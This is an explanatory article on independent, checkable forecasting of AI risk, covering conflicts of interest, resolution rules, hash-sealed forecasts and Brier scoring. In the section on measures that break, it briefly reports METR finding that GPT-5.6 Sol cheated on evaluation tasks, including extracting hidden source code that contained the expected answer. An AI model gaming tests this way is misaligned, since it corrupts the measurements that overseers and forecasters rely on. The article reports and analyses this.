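# Independent and checkable forecasting of AI risk

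## What is an independent AI risk forecast, and why does it matter who makes it?

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some harm by a given date, or of when AI systems will gain an ability that could make such harm possible. Legislators, investors and reporters cite these estimates when they argue over how far to restrain the companies that build the most capable systems. Many of the best-known estimates come from those companies' employees, or from outsiders who depend on the companies for money, models to test or their next job. A forecast is independent to the extent that its maker has nothing to gain or lose from these companies by publishing it.

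Some forecasts put a date on a capability. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that surveys experts and scores predictions, asked its standing panel when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives the median answer as 2050, assuming this happens before 2100. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

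Other forecasts give a probability per year. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of how large language models (LLMs) might help people make biological weapons, asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The year in question was 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study. The median specialist answered 0.3%, or 1.5% if LLMs reach several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The second figure is a conditional forecast, an estimate that assumes something else happens first. Subtracting the first figure from it gives the risk that AI would add, 1.2 percentage points a year.

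The forecasts that draw the most attention give a probability of catastrophe by some distant year. The same institute's panel, for example, put a 2% probability on an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. Unlike most risk estimates, these forecasts lack a base rate, which is the frequency of similar events in the past. An insurer pricing a driver's policy starts from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction through AI has no such comparison group, and that past animal extinctions or industrial revolutions are no substitute. They object that a percentage looks like the output of a tested method when it may be a guess. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the panel.

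### Forecasting and evaluation

An evaluation measures what a system does now. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests developers' models, measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone, based on how long the task takes a human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, reports that this length doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. If a model is found to manage a one-hour task today, anyone with the model and the tasks can repeat the test. Extending the trend by two years gives a task of about eleven hours, which is a forecast because it assumes that the trend will hold.

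The same organisations often do both the measuring and the forecasting, because forecasts rely on measurements. METR's *Why donate?* describes METR's research as central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative effects. It also lists a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies escape control, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Epoch AI, another non-profit, builds mathematics tests for models and also tracks where the trends are heading. The arrangement makes sense, but an organisation that needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model still depends on the developer when it publishes forecasts about that developer.

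### The published numbers

On 17 September 2025 an interviewer at an Axios event in Washington asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He did not specify an event or a deadline, but others have since added both. Axios defined p(doom) for its readers as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", although its post from the event, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, worded the question as whether AI "ends in disaster". A year later the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported his remark as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It linked to the Axios story,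 which does not quote him mentioning extinction or a timeframe.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared that 25% with its own panel's forecasts of a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than one in ten of the people alive at its start within five years.

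Several other estimates circulated in the same months. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his on X in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned with a public warning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 areas of risk, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the thresholds the experts used. The Forecasting Research Institute also publishes forecasts by four AI models on a public dashboard. Amodei had given an earlier figure in an interview with Fortune (2023).

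| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | "this will go wrong" | none | "maybe 10% or 20%" |
| Amodei, September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none | 25% |
| MIT study's 272 experts, late 2025 | over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | over 10% in each of 18 risk areas |
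| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe, over 10% of people dead within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Four AI models (median), September 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe, at least 10% of people dead | 2030; 2050 | 0.47%; 6% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | over 10% |

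Much of the spread comes from differences between the events being forecast rather than between the forecasters. Amodei's 25% lies between two answers the panel gave in the same survey, 2% for mass death and 62% for a large accident, and it is unclear from his words which of these his event more closely resembles. The MIT experts look far gloomier than the panel, but the gap shrinks when the thresholds are more similar. The panel thought that the large accident, if it happens at all, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 15%, close to the MIT study's "over 10%". The match is rough because medians do not strictly multiply and the MIT figure applies to each risk area separately.

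Hubinger's event is more extreme than the panel's and his deadline is earlier than 2050, so anyone who accepts his 10% must give the panel's catastrophe at least a 10% chance by 2050, five times the panel's median. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's figure rises only to 5%. Hubinger and the panel do disagree about the risk itself, and no outcome will show in time who was right.

Readers therefore look at who is speaking, and they draw opposite conclusions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing" ahead of a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon claimed instead that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and express more fear in private. Some people at a company may exaggerate the risk while others understate it. An outsider who suspects that a developer's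 estimate is biased cannot correct for the bias without knowing its direction.

### Independence

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about the court astrologer of Louis XI of France, who correctly predicted that a lady would die within the week. The alarmed king resolved to execute him, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and the king let him live. His answer was worthless as a forecast of either death because the king's power over him had determined what he said.

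Whether a forecast is independent depends on who can reward or punish the forecaster for the answer. If a developer can, the forecast is not independent of that developer, even if the forecaster is honest. In most real cases, independence is a matter of degree. A developer can influence a forecaster through five channels: money, access, career, social ties and tools.

Money is the most visible threat to a forecaster's independence. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems for testing models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

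Access means being able to see information that AI developers keep private. For example, the best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is in the companies' own productivity figures and code records. Because the companies choose who sees these, a forecaster who has been given access has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Career incentives influence forecasters more slowly. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk (Fortune, 2026). Researchers outside the companies who may want a job there later also have a reason to be careful about what they say now. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that the pay at AI companies makes it harder for her organisation to recruit. Social ties can affect forecasts even without payment. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and the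 developers' staff share social networks, which can lead them to make the same errors.

The newest way forecasters depend on AI companies is through their tools. METR takes no money from AI companies but discloses that it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard goes further, because its forecasters are OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. At launch, their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Nothing suggests that either company tuned these estimates, but the companies train the models that produce them. Even the RAND study, which recommends that forecasting institutions be "independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting", used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for its first draft, with human researchers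 directing and checking the text.

### Verifiability

A forecast is verifiable if a stranger could find and grade every forecast by the same source. The stranger needs all of them because forecasters can advertise only their successes. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose Newtonian methods worked poorly, did well this way, according to Harford. Grading also needs an objective measure and a deadline, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked for from the experts he studied. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debate about AI seldom includes either. Their panel of 339 experts exists to collect forecasts that have both.

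A question's resolution is the decision on how it came out, made under rules fixed in advance. A track record is a forecaster's complete set of dated forecasts, with their resolutions and scores. Anyone can use it to check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happened. For example, about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should have happened. A superforecaster is someone researchers selected for being among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

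Without a public record, forecasts change as people repeat them. Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", without giving a probability. Hubinger's "over 10%" was for the next ten years. The Irish Times combined the two into a more than 10% chance of human extinction by 2030. A dated archive also helps with forecasts that are meant to change. On 23 September 2026, Harford gave the dashboard's figure for 2050 as less than 5%, compared with 6% at its launch twelve days earlier. The models make new forecasts every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), so the estimate may have changed, but only the stored weekly values can show whether it did.

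Independence and verifiability are separate properties of a forecast. Suppose a retired actuary with no financial or personal ties to the AI industry says on the radio every year that AI will probably do something terrible before long. Developers have no leverage over her, but listeners cannot check her forecast because "something terrible" and "before long" will fit almost any year. Now suppose a developer's own risk team publishes forty probabilities every January, each with a deadline and a named data source, and posts the scores a year later. Anyone can check these forecasts, but the chief executive sets the team's bonuses, so a forecaster whose number delays a product launch may be paid less.

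Over enough years, the team's scores would reveal any habit of skewing its probabilities, so a good record can partly make up for a lack of independence. This works for events that happen often. But nobody has a scored record on the arrival of AGI, as Sarma and colleagues note, and skill at short, well-defined questions may not carry over to it. Readers can judge a forecast of catastrophe by little besides the forecaster's reasoning and circumstances, so independence matters most for these forecasts.

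### Who issues AI risk forecasts, and who pays

- Developers: executives and staff such as Amodei and Hubinger speak in interviews and posts. Their salaries and shares come from the company whose products they are judging.
- Research institutes: the Forecasting Research Institute, Epoch AI and METR rely largely on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years for the expert panel. RAND paid for its study of AGI forecasts out of its own operating income as well as gifts and grants, as Sarma and colleagues disclose.
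- Forecasting platforms: Metaculus, which pools the public's estimates, lives on grants and paying clients, and prediction markets on trading fees and investors. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen now build specialised AI forecasters, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes.
- Government institutes: the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spend taxpayers' money, mostly on evaluations that other people extend into forecasts.
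- Scenario writers: the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, runs on donations.

Philanthropic funding lets forecasters avoid relying on AI developers for money, but it makes them depend on donors instead. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The same donor has therefore funded both the expert panel and one of the main sources of data on AI trends. The panel's grant came from the donor's programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and a forecaster might fear that a finding of negligible risk would make the next grant less likely. The panel's forecast of 0.3% by 2030 is some evidence that its members did not inflate their estimates for this reason.

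## What makes a forecast checkable by strangers?

A stranger can check a forecast if the forecaster specified, before anyone knew the outcome, what would make it right or wrong. Many published predictions about AI don't meet this standard. In December 2024 the National Law Review printed 65 expert predictions about AI and law for the coming year. Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes splitting them into 141 separate claims and trying to verify each by hand. The experts had given no probabilities, concrete deadlines or criteria for deciding who was right, and many of their claims were so vague that they could hardly turn out wrong.

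### The life of a checkable forecast

The retired actuary's radio warning, that AI will probably do something terrible before long, has the same faults. To make it checkable, she has to pick one terrible thing and settle the details in advance. Her forecast might then look like this:

| Part | The actuary's choice |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system breaks into an organisation's computers without a person approving each step, and the attack causes at least $1 billion in damage |
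| Period | The attack begins between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 |
| Data source | A report by the British or American national cybersecurity agency, out by 30 June 2029 |
| Fallback source | If neither agency gives a damage figure, the middle estimate of three insurers she names now |
| Resolver | A named statistician who takes no money from AI companies and has not forecast the question |
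| Probability | 15%, as of 1 November 2026 |
| Appeal | Anyone may object in public within 30 days of the decision, and a second named person rules on the objection |

The new wording covers much less than the old. If a virus designed with AI kills thousands of people in 2028, the actuary's question still resolves No, although most listeners would think her warning had come true. She would need several such questions to cover what she fears. Each question also needs one deadline for the attack and a later one for resolution, because investigators may take months to establish who carried out an attack and what it cost.

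A data source is most useful when it leaves nothing to interpret. In July 2025 the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked which organisation's model would do best in that year's ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles. The question, *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), gives the opening and closing times to the minute and specifies which column of which leaderboard would decide the answer.

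Who resolves a question matters when something happens that its wording doesn't cover. On Manifold, where people bet play money on questions that other users write, one user listed dozens of possible AI events for 2026 in *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* and promised to resolve any ambiguity by his "best judgement". One event was a stock market listing by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Then xAI merged with SpaceX. A trader asked in the comments whether a SpaceX listing would now count, and the question's writer replied that it would. Either ruling would have been reasonable, and people had already placed bets.

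A time stamp shows that a forecast came before the event. For a question about OpenAI's models, Metaculus (2024) listed an opening date of 4 December 2024, a "spot scoring time" of 9 December 2024, a closing date of 31 December 2025 and a resolution date one day later. The spot scoring time fixes which forecast counts for one of the site's scores. Without such a rule, a forecaster could move to 99% the day before the outcome and appear to have been that confident from the start.

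Forecasters should publish a new forecast alongside the old one, not replace it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, published her predictions for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January. Weeks later, she wrote in another post there, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. She left the January numbers unchanged, so readers can still hold her to them.

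The resolver's decision needs a date and a reason as well. Bright Line Watch, an academic project that surveys experts on American democracy, keeps a searchable list of forecasts by people and AI systems. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows which questions changed after the forecasts came in. The project dates each resolution by when Metaculus recorded it, even if the event happened earlier. A critic who disagrees with a decision can use these changes and dates to reconstruct how the resolver reached it.

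### Sealed forecasts

Some forecasts are unsafe to publish immediately. A virologist who expects a particular AI-assisted method to work within two years may not want to name the method. A hash function, which is a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters, can still let her prove later that she made the forecast today. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts that share a string.

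1. The virologist writes out the whole forecast, including the deadline, the data source and her probability.
2. She adds a salt, a long random string that she keeps secret.
3. She runs the text and the salt through the hash function together, and posts the result somewhere that records the date and that she cannot edit.
4. When the need for secrecy has passed, she publishes the text and the salt. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with the string she posted.

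The salt stops people from finding the forecast by guessing. Suppose a rival knows the wording of the question and wants only the virologist's number. Without a salt, he could hash the text with 0%, then 1%, and so on, and would find her answer in at most 101 tries. A random 32-byte salt has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, far too many to try. She must keep the salt safe, because without it she cannot prove what she wrote.

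A matching hash proves that a forecaster's text existed on the day she posted its hash, but it does not prove that she wrote no other text. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a cheat could write out every combination and post a separate hash for each. One combination is certain to be entirely correct. After the outcomes are known, he could reveal that one, never mention the others, and appear to have predicted all ten.

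A complete, numbered register prevents a forecaster from sealing many forecasts and revealing only those that came true. Before making any forecasts, she announces a single public register under her own name. She enters every sealed forecast in order, and each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry would leave a visible break. Each entry also carries a date by which she must open it, and the resolver gives any entry that stays sealed the worst possible score. If she sealed 1,024 lists of forecasts so that one would be perfect, the register would also show the 1,023 that failed.

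Strangers still have to trust that a forecaster keeps only one register of forecasts. A register first revealed after its forecasts have come true deserves little credit. If a forecast is too dangerous ever to publish, a trusted examiner has to open it in private, and strangers have to take the examiner's word.

### Foresight Arena

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a working system that automates sealed forecasts for AI agents. The system runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers copy, so no single operator can quietly edit it. Its rules are in smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain.

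Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Before the deadline, an agent submits one hash of the round's number, its seven probabilities and a 32-byte salt. After the deadline, it submits the probabilities and the salt, and the contract recomputes the hash to check them. Once the events have happened, the contract reads the outcomes from the record Polymarket itself uses and calculates the agent's score. Anyone can repeat the whole calculation, which also compares the agent's accuracy with that of the market price at the deadline so that an agent gains nothing by merely copying the market.

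The contracts are live, but the results in the April 2026 paper are simulated. Its introduction states that all the numbers come from the blockchain, but its results section states that they come from a simulation and that the model names in its ranking of agents, such as "claude-opus-4-5" and "gpt-5-2", are placeholders. A reader who stopped at the introduction would wrongly credit those models with track records.

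Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that an agent's record "cannot be falsified or selectively reported", but this is true only of a single blockchain address. Anyone can open more addresses, and the operators' relay service pays the transaction fees. The service accepts one sealed entry per agent in each round, but a company could still run a hundred agents and advertise only the best, as in the trick with the 1,024 lists. Preventing this would require tying each address to a real person or firm. The published hash formula also leaves out the agent's address, so unless the contract rejects duplicates, a rival could copy a sealed hash, wait for its owner to reveal the contents, and then reveal the same contents as its own.

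Foresight Arena also uses Polymarket's resolutions, so it repeats any mistakes in them. Its questions are those with the most trading in the previous 24 hours and the most sustained interest, which favours sports, elections and cryptocurrency prices over slow or obscure risks. The technology can prove what an agent forecast and when, but people still have to choose questions worth asking and decide what happened.

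### Ledgers of famous predictions

Most public warnings about AI come from people who never took part in a forecasting system. Several websites now collect these claims and grade them afterwards. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged eleven predictions by 4 September 2026 and settled five. The only one that came true was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four, by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were wrong.

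The ledger's score of one in five for AI forecasters depends on which claims its editors picked. They say they log "the loudest public predictions", and a prediction often gets attention because it is extreme. Someone who made a hundred sober forecasts and one wild one might appear in the ledger only for the wild one. The editors also mark each prediction only as a hit or a miss, so someone who gave an event a 20% chance would get the same mark as someone who was certain of it.

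The editors of AI Forecast Ledger also write the grading rules, sometimes long after a forecast comes due. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The editors created an entry for this claim in June 2026 and marked it as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States had grown from 30,723 to 36,024. That is good evidence against his advice about training. But his forecast was about how well software would read scans, and hospitals can hire more radiologists even when software reads scans well, for instance if doctors order more scans. The editors did not use a test of accuracy, though one might have produced the same verdict.

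The ledger is still useful for checking a single claim, because it links to archived sources and keeps a dated history of each verdict. To judge a forecaster's skill, though, a reader needs all of the forecaster's predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, comes closer to providing this. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades all of them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. These grades are self-assigned, but the report publishes the full list, so anyone can regrade it.

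### When the developer decides the outcome

The developer being assessed often controls the measurements used to check a forecast about AI, a problem weather forecasts don't have because predicting rain doesn't change the rain gauge. The developer runs the tests, chooses what to publish and can redefine the scale.

A survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends to the public, ran into this problem in 2025. To cover dangerous capabilities, it used the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models under its Preparedness Framework. The framework had four levels (low, medium, high and critical) in each of four areas. The survey's 421 respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level by 31 December 2025, before counting any safeguards. The persuasion question, as quoted in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, was "Will an AI system be reported by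 OpenAI" as scoring high or above?

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with a version that tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion and said it would handle that risk in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. The median respondent had put the chance of a high persuasion score at 40%, but the question went unresolved, regardless of how persuasive OpenAI's models were.

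In May 2025 AI Digest announced that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would also end as "ambiguous", because the new framework tracked these dangers differently. By the end of the year the organisers had settled it as Yes, according to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results. The median respondent had given Yes a 30% chance, so the change turned a question that would not have been scored into a miss.

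AI Digest's May text and Epoch AI's table differ even on the starting levels. The text puts OpenAI's model at medium on cybersecurity and low on weapons, while the table has the reverse. The table is probably right, because forecasters in the survey were asked whether cybersecurity would reach medium, and the answer would have been Yes from the start if it had started there.

Forecasters also have to guess how open the developer will be. Epoch AI found that some respondents lowered their forecasts because they expected companies to avoid reporting alarming results. A low probability on such a question could mean that the forecaster thinks the models are weak or that OpenAI will keep quiet about how strong they are, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

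The people who resolve questions can also have ties. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, made the survey's resolution decisions and chose its scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Three of his colleagues competed under their own names, and one came tenth out of 413. Nobody has suggested that he favoured them, but readers would not have to wonder if the resolver had come from outside.

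### Measures that break

Using an outside test instead of a developer's report removes one problem, but a test can change while keeping its name. FrontierMath had three tiers of difficulty when AI Digest wrote its survey question, and Epoch AI added a harder fourth in the summer of 2025, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence. The question referred only to "FrontierMath", so it was unclear whether the new problems counted.

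Results can also be incomplete or late. According to Epoch AI, AI Digest settled its question on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning problems, with a score covering only five. The result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had written up the survey. For Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, the deciding figure again came from the model's developer, in this case Anthropic, which had run the model on 39 of the tasks.

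A measure can also break because of the model's behaviour. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. As METR (2026) reports, the estimate depends heavily on how the testers detect and treat such runs. Manifold has a market on the longest horizon of 2026, with thresholds from 6 to 50 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol alone could settle it in very different ways:

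| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Manifold thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | up to 10 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | all |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | all |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* settles by the longest horizon "as measured by METR", so it is unclear whether a figure METR distrusts should count. Cotra's forecast has the same weakness. Her median for the longest horizon METR would report in 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's result falls well below her median on the first count and far above it on the others. Cotra has since joined METR, so her employer's measurements will decide how well she did. OpenAI's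 communications and legal team also had to approve METR's report before publication.

### Repairs

When a forecasting question depends on a risk scale that a company can change, the simplest fix is to copy the scale's definition into the question. AI Digest could have quoted OpenAI's original criteria for a high persuasion risk and asked a named outside panel to apply them to the models that existed in December 2025. The question would then have remained valid after OpenAI dropped the category. However, the panel would have needed evidence, and a model's developer may have much of the best evidence about its persuasive power.

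The Forecasting Research Institute uses a panel to settle forecasts when no measurement exists. It asks its experts to predict how the panel will later judge the state of AI. This guarantees an answer, but the answer is an opinion and is easy to misread. The institute's report first presented some of these results as plain probabilities. It changed the text after an outside critic objected, according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say AI in 2030 most resembled the "rapid" scenario, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

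Fallback rules deal with sources that change or disappear. AI Digest's survey for 2026 has some, which Manifold reproduces. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses an index that combines many tests into one score. If Epoch changes the method, the resolver should use the latest official scores, but may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous if their meaning has changed. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, on how fast time horizons are growing, allows a new set of METR tasks to replace the old one if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. These rules are better than none, but they leave the resolver much discretion. Stricter rules would name the edition of the test, list the substitute sources in order and state in advance how to count cheating.

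Some questions will lapse anyway, and the usual practice is to annul them and score the rest. That is fair if questions lapse at random. But if a developer tends to withdraw a measure when its results look bad, annulment removes the questions on which worried forecasters would have been right. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion for this reason, but an outsider could not easily tell if it had. A register should therefore list every annulled question, with the forecasts and the reason for annulment, so that readers can check for a pattern.

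Question writers could also have made a lapse in reporting one of the possible answers. Respondents would then have divided their probability among three outcomes: OpenAI reports a high persuasion score, OpenAI keeps the category but reports no such score, or OpenAI stops reporting on persuasion. The question would have resolved to the third outcome in April 2025, and forecasters who had given it a high probability would have earned credit.

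## How many forecasts does it take to prove skill?

Anyone can grade a forecaster's record once every question in it has resolved, but a good score can come from easy questions or luck. A few dozen questions can be enough to reveal a large error about common events. Errors about rare events, which matter most in forecasts of AI catastrophe, can take hundreds or thousands of questions to detect.

### Scoring a single probability

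The Brier score of one forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better. The actuary gave a 15% chance to a billion-dollar attack by an AI system. If the attack happens, she scores (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225, and if it doesn't, she scores 0.15² = 0.0225.

She cannot improve the score she expects by stating anything other than her belief. If she believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected score is

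p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on her report, and it is zero when r equals p. If she believes 15% and reports it honestly, her expected score is 0.1275. It rises to 0.19 if she reports 40% to draw attention to the danger, and to 0.1375 if she reports 5% to please a developer.

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some rules that look just as sensible lack it. Suppose a tournament used the plain difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square. The actuary's expected score would then be 0.255 if she said 15% and only 0.15 if she said 0%, so she would do best by saying 0%. Even a proper rule rewards honesty only if she wants the best expected score, and a contest that pays only the winner can give her a different goal.

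The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is −ln(r) if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. It penalizes errors about small probabilities much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%. Under the Brier score, this error adds 0.0001 to his average penalty, about as much as giving a fair coin a 51% chance of heads. Under the logarithmic score, it adds 0.036, about 180 times as much as the coin error.

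The logarithmic score therefore seems better suited to catastrophes, but a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no later success can offset. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, a mathematical study of how forecasts fare under different scoring rules, leave the logarithmic score out of their main results because its losses have no upper limit.

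### What a Brier score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Murphy's "resolution" measures how well a forecaster separated events that were likely to happen from those that were not. "Sorting" is a clearer name for it, because "resolution" can also mean deciding how a question came out.

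To calculate the parts, a grader groups the forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Sorting is the squared gap between each group's frequency and f, the frequency for all the questions together, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is f(1 − f). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that uncertainty depends only on the questions, so the forecaster can't change it.

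Suppose three people forecast the same 100 questions and 20 of the events happen. Ann says 20% every time. Ben says 10% for half of the questions and 30% for the other half. Five events happen in the first group and 15 in the second. Cara divides the questions as Ben does, but says 50% where he says 30%.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Sorting | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
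| Ann | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.16 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Cara | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben can tell which events are more likely. Cara can do this as well as Ben, yet she scores worse than Ann because she overstates the risk on half the questions. Foster and Hart (2023) give a more extreme example of the difference between Ann and Ben. It rains every second day, and one forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

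Calibration is also easy for an outsider to repair. Someone who knows nothing about AI could look at Cara's record, see that her 50% forecasts come true 30% of the time, and write 30% whenever she says 50% again. Foster and Hart call a more general version of this "calibeating". A simple procedure replaces each probability a forecaster gives with the share of her earlier forecasts at that probability that came true. In the long run, the procedure's Brier score is at least as good as hers would have been with perfect calibration. The procedure cannot improve her sorting, which Foster and Hart consider to be a forecaster's expertise.

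They also found that the choice of scoring rule can change which of two calibrated forecasters ranks higher. In their example, one forecaster matches or beats another under the Brier score but loses under a different proper rule. Organisers should therefore announce the rule before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, they could pick the one that favours their preferred forecaster.

A Brier score means little without the questions behind it, because some sets of questions are more uncertain than others. If 1% of the events in a set happen, someone who says 1% every time scores 0.0099. On fair coin tosses, nobody can expect to do better than 0.25. A forecaster who answers only easy questions will look far better than one who takes on hard ones.

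### Why rare events take so many questions

Suppose a forecaster says 1% on a long list of questions and a critic suspects that the true rate is 3%. The critic wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a forecaster who is right, and an 80% chance of catching one whose events really happen at 3%. The usual normal approximation gives the number of questions needed:

n = [(1.645√(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842√(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236.

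The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% chance of a false accusation and the 80% chance of detecting a wrong forecast. With 236 questions, the critic expects two or three events if the forecaster is right and about seven if the true rate is 3%. The critic accuses the forecaster if there are five or more. The normal approximation is rough with so few events. An exact calculation puts the chance of a false accusation at about 9%, so even 236 questions are somewhat too few.

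Telling two forecasts apart takes more questions when the events are rarer. By the same formula, it takes about 20 questions to tell 10% from 30%, and about 2,400 to tell 0.1% from 0.3%. With one observation a year, it would take more than 250 years to tell apart the specialists' two estimates of annual epidemic risk, 0.3% and 1.5%.

A forecaster's advantage over a good rival can be just as hard to detect, even when the events are common. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many questions an AI agent would need to show that its Brier score is better than the market price's. They assumed that about half the events happen, the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points, and the critic uses the same 5% and 80% standards.

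| True advantage in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of questions.

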